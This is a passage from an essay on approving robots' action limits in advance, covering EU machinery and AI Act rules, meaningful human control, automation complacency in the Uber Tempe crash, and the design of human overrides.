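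The reviewer approves a test before anyone knows the result, so the protection depends on how demanding the test is. Even with no failures in the 300 trials above, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the plan's only stated goal were to "improve performance", the reviewer would have nothing to check.

A warehouse could use this approach for new policy weights, which leave most of the evidence intact. The site owner would approve the release stages and their criteria once, and each new version that passed could go into service. New tools and robot bodies are harder to approve in advance because they change the measurements the proof relies on.

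### The EU rules for machines that change

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for that change. A later physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and if it requires either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

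Read literally, this definition leaves out many changes that matter to an envelope. Suppose a site installs new weights that the manufacturer didn't plan for, and the robot starts to approach people faster. If the remedy is a lower speed setting rather than a new guard, the change isn't a substantial modification. Neither is an update that the manufacturer planned, however large. A site owner therefore needs stricter rules for when an approval ends.

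The rules that confine machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to a defined task and space also require that people can correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how the machine will behave after it goes on sale, according to the farm-machinery association CEMA.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only machines that keep learning in use, or also those whose network stopped learning before sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) reports considerable debate over this and thinks the term covers much more than many engineers would assume. According to IBF Solutions, the European Commission plans to publish a guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026, but only draft chapters are available so far.

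Every machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must record changes to its software or settings. If the filter alone keeps the robot safe, a manufacturer might list the filter but not the policy, so an approval should record the versions of both.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A learned policy behind a conventional filter would probably not need this assessment, because the filter performs the safety function. The filter itself would need it if it used a network that keeps learning in order to recognise people.

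When such a system is built into a machine, the outside body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A certificate for the person detector therefore doesn't establish that the robot brakes in time after a detection. Type-examination certificates for these components last at most five years, and an envelope should also have an end date.

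The Regulation's original start date was 14 January 2027, and a later correction moved it to 20 January, as a table from IBF Solutions shows. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 but did not change the start date, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The amendment exempts machinery from most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, because the Act might have overlapped with the Machinery Regulation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on human oversight and on monitoring products after sale, and apply by 2 August 2028. A robot sold in early 2027 will therefore have to meet the rules on self-evolving behaviour, possibly more than a year before the detailed AI requirements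 apply.

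## Do people keep real authority when they approve limits instead of actions?

Approving limits can give people more authority than watching a robot that moves too fast to correct, but only over the dangers that the limits describe. For this authority to be real, the approver has to understand the limits, be free to refuse them and to narrow or withdraw them later, receive usable records, and have power over the robot that matches their responsibility for it. Without these conditions, the approval may do little more than determine who is blamed.

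### What happens to people who watch reliable machines

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was a safety driver who was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver began steering 0.02 s before the impact, when the car was moving at 39 mph and was about 35 cm from the point of impact.

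The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the driver as the cause. The car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, and Green argues that this made a loss of vigilance inevitable.

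Research on complacency supports part of Green's argument. Ghanem cites a finding by Parasuraman and Manzey that complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), the same researchers explain that people give less attention to whatever a machine already handles. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a trade-off in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at noticing and responding to failures. The driver still chose to use the phone, but a safety plan is poor if it needs one person to stay alert through dozens of uneventful trips.

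Uber had also made her job harder. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one watching the road and the other logging events. According to the NTSB, Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

### The case for deciding in advance

In the opening example, the reviewer had 1.15 s before the arm and the person met. Someone setting that arm's limits could spend a week on the same danger, while they could still do something about it. They could study the stopping measurements, ask for another test, consult the people who work in the cell, and say no.

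Manheim and Homewood accept preset limits for fast machines with a narrow job, but they warn that a person who merely approves predetermined decisions can give a "veneer" of oversight to an automatic process. By that standard, an engineer who set a robot's speed limit has more authority, even when absent, than a supervisor who can't reach the stop button in time.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) similarly argue, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, that people can control a machine without acting close in time to the event. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but also apply it to cars and other robots. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

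*Tracking* means that the machine's behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that matter to them. Software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this test because it was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A separation limit tracks the wish not to hit anybody, since the arm slows when a person approaches and speeds up when they leave. But it doesn't track the wish to avoid spilling a full cup on a laptop, because it responds only to how close people are.

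*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the machine understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but consider the commanders responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap could arise at a robot site if an engineer knows that a filter protects only the gripper, but the manager who signs the approval thinks it protects the whole arm.

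A decision can meet both conditions and still be a bad one. A site owner who knowingly approves a dangerous speed to save money is in control of the robot, so they deserve the blame if it injures someone.

### The objection that this authority is thin

An approver cannot foresee every situation the robot will meet. Reviewing the roughly one million variants of the street crossing described earlier would take almost nine working years at one minute each. The approver is still accountable for what the robot does in all of them, including choices that nobody will ever review.

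This objection is weaker for limits that don't depend on the details of the situation. If the arm can always stop before it reaches a person, the approver doesn't need to know why the person walked over or what the policy's goal was. The objection is much stronger where safety depends on identifying things correctly, such as whether a bottle contains water or bleach. There the approver is accepting a neural network's output in cases they haven't imagined, even if the limit on the form looks precise.

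Even an expert may not be able to assess everything an approval covers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the presence of civilians, the chance that an enemy could take over the software, and the training of its operators. They doubt that commanders can properly assess all this just because a procedure requires it. A warehouse manager has an easier task, but probably also less training and fewer advisers.

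They also say that users should check, before relying on a machine, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers should make this check possible. This duty fits an approver well. If a manufacturer won't disclose which objects its filter ignores, the site owner can't make the check and should refuse the envelope.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

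After the Tempe crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. But Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. The car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an assessment that this braking would have stopped the car in time. The driver had not designed the software or decided how many people should be in the car.

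Elish finds a similar problem in the certification of aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. Action envelopes could shift blame to approvers in the same way. If a robot injures someone without breaking any limit, the manufacturer can show that the filter worked, and suspicion then falls on whoever signed the limits.

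Some investigations avoid this. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public learned of the accidents, almost two years after the first one, months of inquiries had traced them to the software instead of the technicians. Detailed records could help investigators find the correct cause of a robot injury sooner, as the command logs did in the simulated eye injections.

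### The case for a pace people can follow

If a robot can kill or maim and nobody can foresee what it will meet, its owner could slow it enough for a person to judge each situation as it arises. That person might notice hazards the limits don't mention, such as bleach, a frayed strap or a child behind a curtain. A slower robot also does less damage when everyone makes a mistake.

Uber moved in this direction when it resumed testing in December 2018. It lowered its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which cuts the energy of a collision by about 69%. At the lower speed, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 s would cover 30 m before responding, instead of 55 m. Uber also put a second person back in the car, limited driving to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

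In addition to relying on lower speed and people's attention, Uber kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and removed a feature of its own software that had delayed braking after detecting an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 s before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. A simulation by the company responsible is weak evidence, but combining these measures makes sense because a lower speed gives people more time but doesn't make them pay attention, and a slow, uneventful job may even be harder to watch.

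Some tasks also become impractical or more dangerous at a human pace. A surgeon with a foot pedal could only just stop a needle in time if it moved at 0.09 mm/s. At that speed, a 20 mm path inside the eye would take almost four minutes, during which the patient might move. Organisations also face commercial pressure to drop human review. Ghanem expects them to treat a human approval step in a fast process as a bottleneck and remove it.

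Slowing the robot makes most sense when a mistake could cause permanent harm, the protection depends on unreliable recognition, and the task isn't urgent. This is true of a robot lifting a frail patient out of bed, but not of one moving boxes behind a fence. Even a slow robot needs software to enforce its speed limit, so someone still has to approve that limit in advance.

### Applying the conditions

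The table compares the two arrangements. The objection about thin authority applies mainly to the first and last rows, because an approver can refuse or withdraw an envelope without foreseeing everything.

| Condition | Approving limits in advance | Watching a slowed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the limits | Realistic for speed, distance and force; doubtful where a limit relies on learned recognition | Can judge the actual situation, if still paying attention |
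| Can refuse | Yes, if refusal carries no penalty | Yes, for each action |
| Can narrow or withdraw | Yes, but someone must notice the need | Can stop the robot at once, but may not be allowed to change its settings |
| Receives usable records | Essential, because the approver sees few actions directly | Useful for finding what the supervisor missed |
| Has power that matches responsibility | Only with a say over staffing, maintenance and updates | Only if the supervisor can set the pace |

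An approver's freedom to refuse depends on the organisation. One whose manager needs the robot running by Friday may have the formal right to refuse but be unable to use it in practice. After the Tempe crash, Uber made its operational safety team independent of the teams that develop and test its self-driving cars, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. A robot's owner could copy both measures at little expense.

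Records can also be too long to use. A robot arm controlled 500 times a second carries out 14.4 million commands in an eight-hour shift, and no approver will read them all. Approvers need a short summary of how often the filter intervened, which limits it enforced, how close the robot came to people, and which assumptions failed. The full log should still be available for investigating accidents.

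Approvers can become complacent too, although the research above concerns people who monitor machines or follow their advice. If one policy update in 50 has a serious flaw and an approver reviews one update a month, they will see a flawed one about every four years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring the quality of oversight. A site could occasionally plant a flawed proposal among the real ones, keep it away from the robot, and see whether the approver rejects it. This would also give approvers practice.

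### The parallel debate about weapons

The policy debate closest to action envelopes is about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the peace institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends limits on the type of target, the area and duration of operation, and the weapon's effects. It also recommends using such weapons only where no civilians are present. But Boulanin and colleagues insist that decisions made during design or planning can't replace control at the point of use, because the user has to judge the particular attack. For robots, this is a reason not to let a manufacturer's general approval replace the site owner's.

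Boulanin and colleagues also want human supervision, but not as the only safeguard. They quote a description of operating Patriot air-defence missiles as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They also cite a staffing formula for unmanned vehicles that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer. If a robot's arm counts as a payload, ten one-armed robots would need 21 people, which would defeat the purpose of most warehouse robots. The comparison with weapons is limited because a warehouse robot, unlike a weapon, isn't meant to cause harm, so it can usually stop when in doubt without failing at its purpose.

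### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the text as of July 2026, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override that output and interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". These duties apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate to the risk, level of autonomy and context.

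Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each movement of a robot, so an action envelope could form part of the oversight, with a backup controller providing the safe halt. Approving the envelope before the robot starts would not be enough, because people must also be able to oversee the system during use. The article doesn't explicitly give them the power to narrow the limits, so a company could follow the article's wording and still leave the overseer with only a stop button.

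The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness probably won't help much if training does little to reduce complacency. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. In Tempe, a warning in a manual would not have changed the context, which included the reduced crew and the 72 uneventful runs.

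No robot maker has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Robots that count as machinery are exempt from the article itself, but equivalent requirements apply to them from the later date. EUROGIP explains that, in principle, manufacturers should therefore not have to assess the same safety component separately under two laws. Medical devices remain under the AI Act, so Article 14 should cover many surgical robots. However, manufacturers can keep selling a model without complying if it was on the market before the start date and they don't significantly change its design.

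### When a person may exceed the envelope

Anyone near a robot should be able to make it stop, but overriding a limit needs stricter rules. Suppose an arm has trapped a worker against a shelf, and its filter forbids any movement within 0.25 m of a person. The filter may then block the movement that would free the worker. A trained colleague needs a way to override the distance limit while the speed and force limits stay on. The arm could move slowly while the colleague holds a switch and stop when they let go.

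The envelope should override a person's command when harm would occur before they could correct a mistake, especially if the limit mainly protects other people rather than the operator, as the F-16's ground-collision system does. Airlines treat collision avoidance roughly this way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that pilots normally defer to the automatic system in a split-second emergency, but may override it in defined cases, such as when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously not following its instructions.

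People need accurate information to use an override well. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the automatic system started pumps to cool the reactor. Elish recounts that the operators shut them off because misleading readings suggested there was too much water, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core. More than a third of the core melted. The operators could overrule the system but had no good way of knowing that it was right. A robot's override panel should therefore show which limit is blocking the movement and which sensor reading triggered it.

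Sometimes the envelope relies on bad information. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the software that normally prevents a stall stopped doing so. This gave the pilots full authority when they least understood the situation, and two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Its angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

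A robot that loses a sensor should reach a safe condition, if it has one, before it gives a person wider control, and a low speed limit should stay in force. Every override should expire after a set time, because an override that nobody cancels changes the envelope without a new approval.
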